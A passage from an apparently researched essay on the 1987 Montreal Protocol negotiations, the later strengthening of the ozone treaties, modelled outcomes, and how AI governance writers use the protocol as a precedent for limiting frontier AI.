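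The new proposal was still far from the American one. The Community wanted to start with CFC-11 and CFC-12 and decide about further measures after a review, while the United States wanted the treaty to schedule deep cuts from the outset. Canada proposed a worldwide limit on emissions, with each country's share based three-quarters on national income and one-quarter on population. A delegate from a developing country objected that this formula discriminated against poor countries. Canada replied that the limits would at first be strictest for the main producers.

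Delegates disagreed about which chemicals they were allowed to discuss. Many insisted that UNEP had authorised a protocol only on fully halogenated CFCs, which excluded halons. An equal number thought a treaty to protect the ozone layer should cover anything that threatened it. The chairman, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, postponed the question.

At the second session, in Vienna from 23 to 27 February, Lang suggested a freeze at 1986 production levels and a 20 per cent cut within three years of signing. Benedick called a 20 per cent cut "totally unacceptable" and "simply ridiculous". He said just stopping the build-up of CFCs would take an immediate 85 per cent cut.

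Delegates made more progress in Geneva at the end of April. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported agreement in principle on a freeze in 1990 and a 20 per cent cut by 1992, although American experts said this did not go far enough. The White House background paper for the May cabinet meeting gave 1994 as the date for the same cut, based on the treaty's expected start two years later than the newspaper's dates imply. Lang's text also contained the further 30 per cent cut that American agencies were arguing over.

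The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had wanted to control only CFC-11 and CFC-12. By May, according to the same paper, they might accept CFC-113, CFC-114, CFC-115 and halons if UNEP ruled in June that the protocol could cover them. The following table traces the proposals.

| Date and proposer | Substances | Limits | Basis for counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985, Community | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | No new capacity; aerosols 30% below 1976 | Plant capacity and aerosol use |
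| December 1986, Community | CFC-11 and CFC-12, perhaps others | Freeze, possibly at 1986 level | Production |
| December 1986, United States | CFCs and halons | Freeze, then cuts of up to 95% | Production plus imports minus exports and destruction |
| February 1987, chairman | CFCs | Freeze, then a 20% cut | Production |
| April 1987, chairman | CFC-11, 12 and 113; 114 and 115 in brackets | Freeze, 20% cut, possible further 30% | Production and consumption, details unsettled |
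| September 1987, protocol | Five CFCs and three halons | CFCs: freeze, 20% cut, then 50%; halons: freeze | Production and consumption separately |

The cuts became deeper over these nine months, but the first one was pushed back. In February Lang had wanted the 20 per cent cut by about 1990, and the protocol set it for July 1993.

### How to count a tonne of CFC

The hardest dispute was over what the percentages would apply to. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, uses 60 and exports 40. If a treaty halves its production to 50 tonnes, it can stop exporting and keep all 50. Its own use then falls by only a sixth, while its foreign customers lose all 40 tonnes they bought from it. If the treaty cuts production by 20 per cent instead, the country can still use 60 tonnes by reducing its exports to 20.

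The Community wanted to count production this way. Reinstein thought this would have given the Europeans "a lock on the global market", because they could meet domestic demand first and decide which foreign customers to supply. At the December session, one delegate had warned that a freeze on production would create a monopoly for existing producers.

The Americans wanted to count roughly what a country used, which they called adjusted production. In the example, the country would have to cut its use from 60 tonnes to 30, while importing countries would have their own limits and could buy from any supplier. But this rule alone would not have restricted exports to countries outside the treaty. The Community's supporters also argued that governments could check a handful of factories more easily than they could track every shipment and refrigerator.

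According to Reinstein, he and a friend at the Commission worked out a compromise over dinner. Governments would limit both production and consumption. Both men had instructions to hold their opposing positions, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to propose it. Reinstein says the Europeans accepted it fairly easily, while EPA held out until the final week in Montreal and he had to override its objections in Washington. His account flatters him, but it is a useful corrective to Benedick's, in which nearly all the obstruction was European.

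Ogden (1988) explains in *The Montreal Protocol* that exports to other parties count towards the producer's production limit and the importer's consumption limit. European producers therefore could not freely expand their exports or keep the whole supply for customers at home.

The compromise also let companies move production between countries so they could run fewer plants closer to full capacity. Reinstein said a plant becomes uneconomic below about 70 per cent of capacity. European plants had been running at 65 per cent before any cuts began, so their owners had good reason to want this provision.

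The Community also gained a rule in Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* that lets members of a "regional economic integration organization" meet their consumption limits jointly, as long as their combined consumption stays within the total allowed. If West Germany and Spain had each consumed 100 tonnes in 1986, each would normally have to come down to 50. Under a joint arrangement, West Germany could come down to 20 and Spain only to 80. The ozone layer would be no worse off, and the Community would not have to police twelve separate national quotas within a common market.

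The rule applies only to consumption, and only if the Community and every one of its members join the protocol and tell its secretariat how they will carry out their obligations. Without this condition, a member could have stayed outside the protocol and still benefited from the common market in CFCs. Nangle's list of signatories shows that only eight of the twelve members signed on 16 September 1987. Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg and Spain did not, so the Community could not yet use the rule it had won.

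### What moved the reluctant governments

New evidence on ozone probably had some effect. William Mansfield, UNEP's deputy head, mentioned the deepening Antarctic hole when he opened the December 1986 session, and Argentina's delegate worried aloud that it was close to South America, although the Americans kept the hole out of their formal case. But the Community's representative cited world opinion, which favoured stricter controls, to explain why it was ready to go further than before. British scientists had discovered the hole, yet Britain was still among the most reluctant governments almost two years later. Since the evidence was available to every government, it cannot by itself explain why West Germany moved so much earlier.

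Domestic politics is a better explanation for West Germany. The Green Party had entered the federal parliament in 1983 and increased its share of the vote to 8.3 per cent in January 1987, a month before Kraus announced that his government would seek a 50 per cent cut. The timing is only suggestive, since Kraus did not mention the Greens. But his government took this position even though West Germany had a large CFC producer. Governments adopted the 50 per cent figure in September. This explanation does not account for why Britain and France gave way.

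They may have feared losing access to the American market. In early 1987 US senators introduced two bills to phase out 95 per cent of CFCs, and *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, a set of teaching notes, lists a threat by Congress of unilateral cuts and trade bans. The draft treaty would also stop parties from buying CFCs from countries outside it. This was a serious prospect for producers that exported 40 per cent of their output.

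The Community had leverage too. Under the two-thirds rule for entry into force, a treaty without the Community would have needed almost every other large consumer to join, including Japan and the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department's staff also doubted that American pressure would work, since Europeans were still filling spray cans with CFCs nine years after the American ban. The threat made in Washington is much easier to document than its effect on the British or French governments.

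The treaty's terms made it easier for the Europeans to sign. They had almost six years before the first cut and nearly eleven before the second. They also still had CFC sprays to give up, which the Americans did not. In 1983 about a third of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold by the main producers went into aerosols, and a country with that mix could get two-thirds of the way to a 50 per cent cut by changing propellants. The final treaty was therefore in some ways easier for the Europeans than for the Americans, who had once proposed one that would have required almost no change from them.

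These terms are the most likely reason Britain and France could accept a treaty they had not wanted. They do not explain why the two governments agreed to make further cuts, which the Community's own proposals would not have required. Pressure from West Germany and the United States is a more plausible explanation for that, though the evidence comes largely from Americans.

The Community moved much further in March 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* reports that the Community's environment ministers agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000 and to cut both by 85 per cent as soon as possible. Lord Caithness, speaking for Britain's environment ministry, called it "a quantum leap forward". By then scientists had the proof they had lacked in 1987. That may not have been the only reason for the change, since producers had also had another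 eighteen months to work on substitutes. But the forecast alone had never brought the Community close to a complete ban.

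## What the 1987 cuts would have achieved without later proof

The Montreal Protocol's original terms would have achieved a good deal less than the later, stricter ones. The 1987 agreement required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Six months after the signing, scientists had the proof they had lacked in Montreal, and governments then replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is now recovering under those stricter limits, but people who cite the Protocol as action on a forecast often credit the 1987 agreement with everything that followed.

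### The Ozone Trends Panel

NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in late 1986, with UNEP, NOAA and other bodies, to determine which of the conflicting ozone records were reliable. Robert Watson chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. They re-examined the instruments and the original readings.

The satellite record exaggerated the loss. Its instrument compared sunlight scattered back from the Earth with sunlight reflected off a plate on the spacecraft. The plate had darkened in orbit, more at some wavelengths than at others, which made ozone seem to fall faster than it had. The panel corrected the satellite readings by matching them to ground measurements.

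The ground stations had the opposite problem. Earlier analysts had mostly looked for a single trend covering the whole year and had found almost none. Rowland's student Neil Harris and others calculated a separate trend for each month, and a decline appeared in winter. After allowing for the solar cycle and other natural variations, the panel reported these changes in total ozone over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986:

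| Latitude | Whole year | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–64° N | −2.3% | −6.2% | +0.4% |
| 40–52° N | −3.0% | −4.7% | −2.1% |
| 30–39° N | −1.7% | −2.3% | −1.9% |

New York, London and Paris all lie in the middle band. Winter losses in the two northern bands were larger than the models had predicted, but they added less to people's ultraviolet exposure than the same losses would have in summer, because the winter sun is weak.

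The panel was confident that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Over populated latitudes, it said only that CFCs and other trace gases might explain all or part of the decline. Grundmann and Benedick disagree about whether the panel settled the cause, and each is partly right. But politicians no longer had to rely on a forecast, because ozone had measurably declined over their own voters and the main suspected cause was the chemicals they had just agreed to limit. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

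### London and Copenhagen

At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, about 80 governments declared that they wanted to end the use of CFCs by 2000. They made this binding in London in June 1990 and brought the date forward in Copenhagen in November 1992. The limits for industrial countries, shown in the table, allowed exceptions for essential uses.

| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
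|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | 50% cut from mid-1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| The three halons | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | No limit | Phase-out by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 |

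The 1987 treaty left out carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, chlorine compounds used as solvents and in making other chemicals. A factory could have replaced a controlled CFC solvent with methyl chloroform and gone on releasing chlorine. HCFCs, which were among the substitutes for CFCs, do less damage because most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, so governments allowed industry to use them for decades longer.

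Developing countries were the other large gap. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people. If both had joined on the 1987 terms and used their full allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production in 1987.

In London, governments created a fund to deal with this. Industrial countries promised $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol, to pay the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects.

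The United States nearly blocked the fund. In the spring of 1990 the White House refused to contribute new money, and it changed its mind only shortly before the London meeting. The Ozone Trends Panel had reported two years earlier, so proof of harm was not enough to settle who should pay.

### Skin cancer under three sets of limits

*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Harry Slaper, Guus Velders and colleagues, *Nature*, 1996) came closest to measuring what the 1987 terms would have achieved. It compared a world with no restrictions, one that kept to the 1987 protocol, and one that followed the 1992 Copenhagen terms.

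For each case, they calculated how much chlorine and bromine would reach the stratosphere from the emissions allowed. They estimated the resulting ozone loss using losses that satellites had already measured, then calculated how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and how many more people in the United States and north-western Europe would develop skin cancer. Because the risk depends on exposure over a lifetime, cancer rates in their model respond to changes in ozone decades later.

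| Limits | Effect on the incidence of skin cancer |
|---|---|
| None | Up to four times as high by 2100, and still rising |
| Montreal, 1987 | Up to twice as high by 2100, and still rising |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Peaks almost 10% higher around 2060, then falls |

With no limits, cancer cases rise by about 300 per cent by 2100, compared with about 100 per cent under the 1987 terms. On these figures, the original treaty would have prevented roughly two-thirds of the extra cases in that year, a large benefit for an agreement made before anyone had proved the harm. But chlorine would have kept accumulating under a 50 per cent cut, so the 1987 terms would have slowed the growth in cancer without stopping it, and the problem ends only under the 1992 terms.

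American officials had expected the 1987 terms to achieve much more. In 1988 EPA forecast that the protocol would limit ozone loss to 1.2 per cent by 2100, far too little to double skin cancer. EPA left the reactions on particles out of its model, in which other gases offset much of the damage, whereas Slaper and his colleagues started from observed losses. A government that kept trusting the forecasts of 1987 could therefore have believed that the 50 per cent cut was nearly sufficient, and would have had little reason to demand more.

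The study's ranking of the three cases is much more reliable than its numbers. Its estimates for 2100 extend a relationship observed in the 1980s to chlorine levels far above any that scientists had measured, and they assume that people will not change their habits in the sun. The results also depend on how fast CFC use would have grown without a treaty, which nobody can know. The 1987 case assumes that no country or company goes further than the protocol requires, although several had begun to do so within months of its signing.

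### Simulations of a world without controls

In a better-known study, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman, Luke Oman and colleagues modelled the "world avoided", in which governments never limited these chemicals at all. Their model calculated chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds together, so a loss of ozone could change air circulation, which could then cause further losses. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year.

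The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. If the 1980 average was about 310 Dobson units, about 100 would remain in 2065. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, scientists define the Antarctic ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units overhead. The simulated global average in 2065 would be well below that threshold.

Much of the later loss comes from a process that no 1980s forecast included. Air in the tropics rises faster, which cools the lower stratosphere there until it is cold enough for the particle reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays fairly steady until about 2053 and is almost gone by 2058. By 2060, sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer has more than doubled.

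EPA's one-column model had projected an ozone loss of about 40 per cent in 2075 if CFC use grew by 2.7 per cent a year. The later and much better model projected a larger loss in 2065, with CFC use growing only slightly faster. The extreme forecasts of 1987 were hard to defend with the models then available, but on this evidence they were too low.

Newman and colleagues compared their simulation with one in which the chemicals declined as expected under the amended treaty. The difference measures the combined benefit of Montreal, London, Copenhagen and the later changes. Newman and colleagues did not simulate the 1987 terms alone, so the 67 per cent includes the benefit of the later phase-outs and cannot be attributed solely to the agreement signed in Montreal.

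The simulation also assumes that nobody ever reacts. Production grows by 3 per cent a year and is ten times as large in 2065 as in 1987, even as ozone disappears and people sunburn more quickly every summer. Governments would surely have intervened long before then. The 67 per cent is the ozone loss if they never acted, which is much greater than the loss if they had acted ten or twenty years late.

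Martyn Chipperfield, Sandip Dhomse and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by studying only past years in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015). They ran a model with the actual weather up to 2013 but let chlorine and bromine keep rising. In the model, the Antarctic hole became 40 per cent larger, the loss over the northern middle latitudes more than doubled to about 15 per cent, and a deep ozone hole opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Some of the avoided loss must be due to the 1987 terms, which took effect first, but by 2013 the industrial countries had been under the stricter limits for most of the treaty's life.

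### Start small, then strengthen

Admirers of the protocol defend the 1987 cuts as the first stage of a method they call "start and strengthen", in which governments agree to a modest first step and the treaty then makes further steps easier. They argue that the 1987 terms should not be judged by their effect in 2100, because hardly anyone expected them to last that long.

The argument depends on three features of the treaty. First, the initial cuts were small and distant enough for reluctant governments to accept, but certain enough for companies to start looking for substitutes. Second, the parties had to review the limits regularly. Third, they could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by an adjustment. An adjustment needs no ratification and binds every party six months after notification, unless the decision sets another date. Adding new chemicals or institutions required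 an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

London and Copenhagen allow a direct comparison, since governments used both procedures at each meeting:

| Decision | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| London adjustment: CFCs and halons | June 1990 | March 1991 |
| London amendment: new chemicals and the fund | June 1990 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen adjustment: faster phase-outs | November 1992 | September 1993 |
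| Copenhagen amendment: HCFCs and methyl bromide | November 1992 | June 1994 |

The same governments approved the London adjustment and amendment on the same day, but the adjustment took effect in just over eight months and the amendment in more than two years. The amendment also at first applied only to the states that had ratified it, while the adjustment applied to every party to the protocol.

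An obvious objection is that the forecast led only to partial cuts, and that governments agreed to a phase-out only after scientists had proved the harm by measuring ozone losses and had raised a new alarm. Governments tightened the treaty in London after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported. Before they met again in Copenhagen, the international assessment of 1991 reported that ozone was also declining in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. Then in February 1992 NASA announced record levels of chlorine monoxide in the far north and warned that an ozone hole might open over populated countries. Within days the US Senate had voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush had moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. The northern hole did not appear that year, but nine months after NASA's warning governments adopted almost the same deadline in Copenhagen.

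The dates support the objection, but defenders of the treaty can reply that without the 1987 agreement, governments would have acted on the same proof more slowly. Governments needed 25 months to get from the opening of formal talks in December 1986 to a treaty in force, even after several years of argument over spray cans and factories. If they had started in March 1988, they would still have been arguing about how to count a tonne of CFC at the time they in fact agreed to abolish it. They would probably have moved faster with proof, so the treaty may have saved only a year or two, which was still worthwhile on Mégie's figures.

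Industry had also begun to change before the panel reported. In January 1988, four months after the treaty was signed and two months before the measured losses were published, the American telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced a solvent made partly from citrus fruit that could replace CFC-113 in cleaning circuit boards. In 1989 the protocol's technology panel, which included many engineers from companies that used CFCs, concluded that industry could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. Parson regards such panels as central to the treaty's success. Companies now had to reduce their use of CFCs, which gave them a reason to share what they knew, and this information persuaded governments that deeper cuts were affordable.

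The outcome without later proof is less certain. The 50 per cent cut would probably have survived, since the voting rules made it hard to cancel. Some tightening also seems likely, because substitutes were arriving and the State Department had wanted a 95 per cent cut based on the forecast alone. But DuPont had opposed deep cuts until the panel reported, and the European Community had accepted 50 per cent with difficulty. A complete phase-out by 1996 is very hard to imagine. The reviews gave governments a regular occasion to act on new evidence, but without new evidence governments would have had much less reason to act.

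### The ozone layer in 2026

Governments have continued to use the method. Their scientific panel reports every three or four years and alerts them to new problems, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). In Kigali in 2016, the parties extended the protocol to HFCs, the substitutes that contain no chlorine but strongly warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

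The chemicals are leaving the air slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their amount over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole. The international assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

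One year's ozone hole is weak evidence about the recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, and WMO (2026) puts its peak ozone deficit at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole, which kept a larger area cold enough for the reactions on polar clouds. Paul Newman, who led the "world avoided" study, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Its average area was 9.6 million square miles, so the decline in these chemicals made it perhaps a tenth to a sixth smaller.

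Because weather can hide ozone recovery or look like it, scientists needed a way to tell the two apart. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues used a method from climate research. They modelled how ozone should increase at each height and in each month as ozone-depleting substances declined. Natural variation is unlikely to produce this pattern, or "fingerprint", by chance. They then looked for it in satellite measurements made since 2005. By 2018 the match was strong enough to attribute the recovery to the decline in these substances with 95 per cent confidence.

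In 1986, Solomon had helped explain the hole. The 2025 study tests the other part of the theory, that ozone should return once the chlorine declines. It detects only the beginning of a recovery, and it cannot separate the effect of the 1987 cuts from that of the phase-outs, because only their combined effect has been observed.

When governments strengthened the treaty in London in 1990, they also changed its definition of production to leave out feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. This seemed safe as long as very little escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now put emissions at typically 3.6 per cent of feedstock production, rather than the 0.5 per cent assumed in their reference case, and production is rising. They calculate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than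 expected, with a range of six to eleven.

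## What writers on AI take from the ozone treaties

Several writers on AI governance cite the Montreal Protocol, though few give it more than a paragraph. They use it to show that states can ban a dangerous technology, to list conditions for success that AI may not meet, or as a model for the structure of an AI treaty. They often merge events that took place over five years, writing that scientists found the ozone hole and blamed CFCs, and that the world then agreed to eliminate them. Only some of their conclusions depend on this mistake.

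### A precedent for banning a technology

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a set amount of computing power, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit. The controls would apply before anyone built a dangerous system, because a model can gain capabilities quickly during training and an audit of the finished model may come too late.

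Hausenloy and colleagues mention ozone only in their conclusion, next to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. They write that the international community agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists discovered that the chemicals were creating a hole in the ozone layer. From this and other examples they conclude that countries "have come together to restrict the proliferation of dangerous technologies".

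That order of events fits London in 1990 but not Montreal in 1987. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and the treaty required only a 50 per cent cut. Governments did act before they had proof, which is what Hausenloy and colleagues want them to do about AI. But this history also weakens the proposal, because without proof governments agreed only to a partial cut, while the consortium would need a complete ban on outside development above the limit from the start.

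CFCs had also been on sale for about half a century when governments agreed to limit them in 1987, whereas the consortium would stop companies from building systems that do not yet exist. Private companies went on making CFCs, and later their substitutes, under the treaty, and no international body took over the industry. The protocol therefore offers some support for a moratorium, but it is not a precedent for giving the consortium a monopoly.

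Other parts of the proposal resemble the protocol more closely, although Hausenloy and colleagues do not point this out. They would restrict exports of AI chips to states outside the agreement, much as the protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-parties. They would also lower the computing limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, and the protocol's adjustment procedure shows how a treaty can tighten a limit quickly. Both comparisons hold regardless of why governments signed the protocol in 1987.

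Hausenloy and colleagues also say the world moved from CFCs to "safer" HFCs. HFCs are safer for the ozone layer, but the blog essay *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) points out that some of them warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide. The consortium's main task would be to develop safer kinds of AI, so it could face a similar difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a method for getting the same performance from a smaller, more controllable model could, if it leaked, make the largest models much more powerful.

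### An answer to inevitability

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, uses the protocol to argue against fatalism about AI. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the centre's podcast Your Undivided Attention, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin interview Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole. Harris hopes the story will break "the spell we're under of inevitability". He imagines a Montreal Protocol for AI that would bring governments and their AI companies together to share information and agree on standards. The centre's newsletter about the episode, *From Ozone to AI*, concludes that people can solve a crisis when they see it clearly.

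The Center for Humane Technology (2025) greatly exaggerates what happened in 1987. It writes on the episode's web page that all 198 members of the United Nations came to Montreal to sign an agreement to phase out the chemicals. Only 24 states and the European Community signed that day, and they agreed to halve CFCs rather than phase them out. The Center gives the figure of 198 as a correction to Harris, who had put the number of signatories at 190, but 198 is roughly the treaty's membership today.

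Solomon gives the right number, about 25, but makes the opposite mistake about the terms, describing the original protocol as a freeze on production and leaving out the two later cuts it required. She also says that spray cans accounted for 75 per cent of world CFC use when the hole appeared. In the European Commission's figures for 1983, they accounted for about a third of the main producers' sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The share matters because Solomon thinks the treaty might never have happened if American consumers had not given up sprays. By the mid-1980s, most CFCs went into products that shoppers could not avoid as easily.

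None of these errors affects the argument against inevitability. Two dozen governments agreed to a 50 per cent cut, which is enough to disprove the claim that states can never agree to limit a profitable technology. But we can infer little from this about how likely states are to agree to limit AI.

Solomon was less hopeful than her hosts. When Harris compared AI with ozone, she replied that there "may be a big difference", because the public had demanded action on ozone and AI companies are thinking about the enormous sums they could make. She believes that people act on an environmental problem when it is personal, perceptible and practical to solve, and she doubts that most people understand AI well enough to press for change. Yet ozone was not a leading public concern in the United States around the time of the signing, so governments can agree to limits without intense public pressure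 at that moment. It is harder to say whether they would have agreed without the consumer boycott of the 1970s, which had helped lead to the agreement.

The podcast *Your Undivided Attention* is more accurate than most accounts about CFC substitutes. Solomon calls it an "urban myth" that companies had them ready before the treaty, and Raskin and Harris conclude that firms will not look for another way to build AI until someone pressures them. EPA's panel on substitutes had reached much the same conclusion about CFCs in 1987. The argument applies to AI only if there is a safer way to build it.

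Solomon also suggests asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. Lead and CFCs stay in the environment for a long time, so she would treat mistakes with them differently from ones that people could quickly reverse. The precautionary case for controls in the 1970s was based on the same reasoning and did not depend on the ozone hole.

### Conditions that AI may not meet

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) present the protocol as evidence that international cooperation works when there is clear scientific consensus on the risks, alternative technologies can be identified, and economic arrangements address concerns about who pays. They suggest that AI governance could copy some of this through joint safety research and payments to countries or companies that safety measures put at a disadvantage. But they warn that AI may need new kinds of institutions because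 it develops faster, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

Their three conditions describe the London meeting much better than the Montreal one:

| Condition | September 1987 | June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Scientists agreed on the basic chemistry, but not on the size of the loss or the cause of the hole | Scientists had measured losses over populated latitudes and blamed man-made chlorine for the hole |
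| Alternative technologies | Chemists had identified candidates that nobody could buy in quantity | A technical panel had concluded that industry could cut the five CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000 |
| Economic arrangements | Developing countries had a ten-year delay and a promise of help with no amounts | Governments created a fund of $160 million to $240 million |

The list is more useful as a guide to what a first, modest AI agreement should try to bring about than as a test to pass before negotiating. Grey and Segerie do not recommend using it as a test, but a reader could easily take it that way, and an official who did would have advised governments against negotiating in 1987. The treaty helped to create the second and third conditions by giving companies a reason to develop substitutes and developing countries something to bargain over.

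Elsewhere in the chapter, Grey and Segerie use CFCs as an example of an accident, in which inventors damaged the ozone layer without knowing it. That description fits the first four decades of CFC use, but not the years after Molina and Rowland published their warning. Grey and Segerie also describe the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and that by the time they do, it is too deeply embedded to change easily. They do not apply the dilemma to CFCs, which are a partial counterexample. Refrigerators, foams and electronics factories all depended on the chemicals, yet industrial countries agreed to phase them out within nine years of the protocol's signing.

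Other writers start from climate change, including Tamminen (2026) in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*. *What AI governance can learn from climate* does the same. It is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. When a reader asked for practical lessons, the post's author pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which the author said had worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on. The author argued that AI regulators should therefore legally bar the release of models with certain scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

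The protocol's limits were measurable, but they applied to tonnes of chemicals, and no reading of the ozone layer triggered the cuts. A closer equivalent for AI would be a limit on something developers use, such as computing power. A capability test is meant to measure the danger itself, and governments in 1987 could not agree on how dangerous CFCs were. The post also recommends making it costly to stay outside an AI agreement, and cites the protocol's trade measures. That lesson is accurate, because the measures were in the 1987 text.

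### Borrowing the structure

Finke (2026) makes the most detailed use of the treaties as a model, in the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, and asks how they should decide when to raise the cap. Nobody yet knows what would make further development safe, so he suggests a two-stage agreement. He compares this with the Vienna Convention, whose signatories committed to research because they were too unsure to commit to specific measures.

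Finke's plan reverses the order of the ozone treaties. Governments at Vienna began with research and left limits for later. Under his plan, governments would start with limits and spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. His reason is the speed of AI development, whose exponential growth he contrasts with the slow, "approximately linear" depletion of ozone.

Ozone depletion was slow but not linear. Rising chlorine had no visible effect on Antarctic ozone until the ozone began to collapse. This correction strengthens Finke's case for starting with limits, because even ozone depletion, the slower problem, gave little warning.

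His account of Vienna needs a larger correction. The convention set no limits partly because of scientific doubt, but also because the Toronto Group and the European Community disagreed over whose industry would bear the cost. The convention's research programme did not produce the protocol, since the convention entered into force only a year after governments had signed the protocol in Montreal. Those governments relied on a scientific assessment that had begun before Vienna. For AI, this suggests that five years of research might not settle when to raise the cap if the signatories disagree because their interests differ.

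A treaty's rule for deadlock can determine whether its limits stay in force. Under the 1987 protocol, the final cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to cancel it. Finke proposes an AI agreement that would end after five years. If the parties could not agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, they could agree to extend it by two years or terminate it. A state that wanted the limits to lapse would apparently only have to withhold its consent to an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity seemed too hard. He also warns that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the final years preparing to expand.

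These terms would make the agreement easier to join, which is one of his aims. But to borrow the feature that protected the ozone treaty's deeper cut, negotiators would have to keep the cap in place until enough parties agreed to raise it.

### Doubts about the comparison

A full-length published critique of the ozone comparison for AI is hard to find. The bluntest objection is a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Tom Dlal, who marked the protocol's anniversary on 16 September 2024 by praising it as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. The commenter replied that people wrongly treat the protocol as a good sign for climate change, AI and biosecurity, when ozone loss was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve". The reasons given were that the industry was heavily concentrated, it had very few plants, and substitution was very easy.

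The comment is right about the industry, but substitution looks easier in hindsight than it did in 1987, when the new chemicals were still years from the market. Another commenter in the thread also cited concentration, but to defend the comparison rather than reject it, arguing that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, all in one country, so governments could fairly easily pause them for a while. Neither commenter showed how much concentration had contributed to the ozone treaty.

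One problem with arguing from a single precedent is that the outcome alone cannot show which conditions were necessary. In 1987 governments had a credible forecast, an alarming discovery, a concentrated industry and a favourable estimate of costs, all at once. Comparisons within the case help, though they are all between decisions about CFCs. Some countries banned CFC spray cans before anyone knew of the ozone hole, and European governments with the same forecast wanted different limits.

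The choice of precedent creates another problem, because people cite the Montreal Protocol precisely because it succeeded. Suppose one person thinks governments agree to binding limits in 80 per cent of cases where scientists forecast serious harm, and another thinks they do so in 10 per cent. If someone picks a case at random and it is a success, the evidence favours the optimist by 8 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). Now suppose an advocate looks through 20 unrelated cases and reports one success. The optimist would have been almost certain that the search would find one. But even on the pessimist's view, the chance of finding at least one is:

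1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The same success now supports the optimist's view by only about 1.14 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a famous success should change a sceptic's mind less than its admirers expect.

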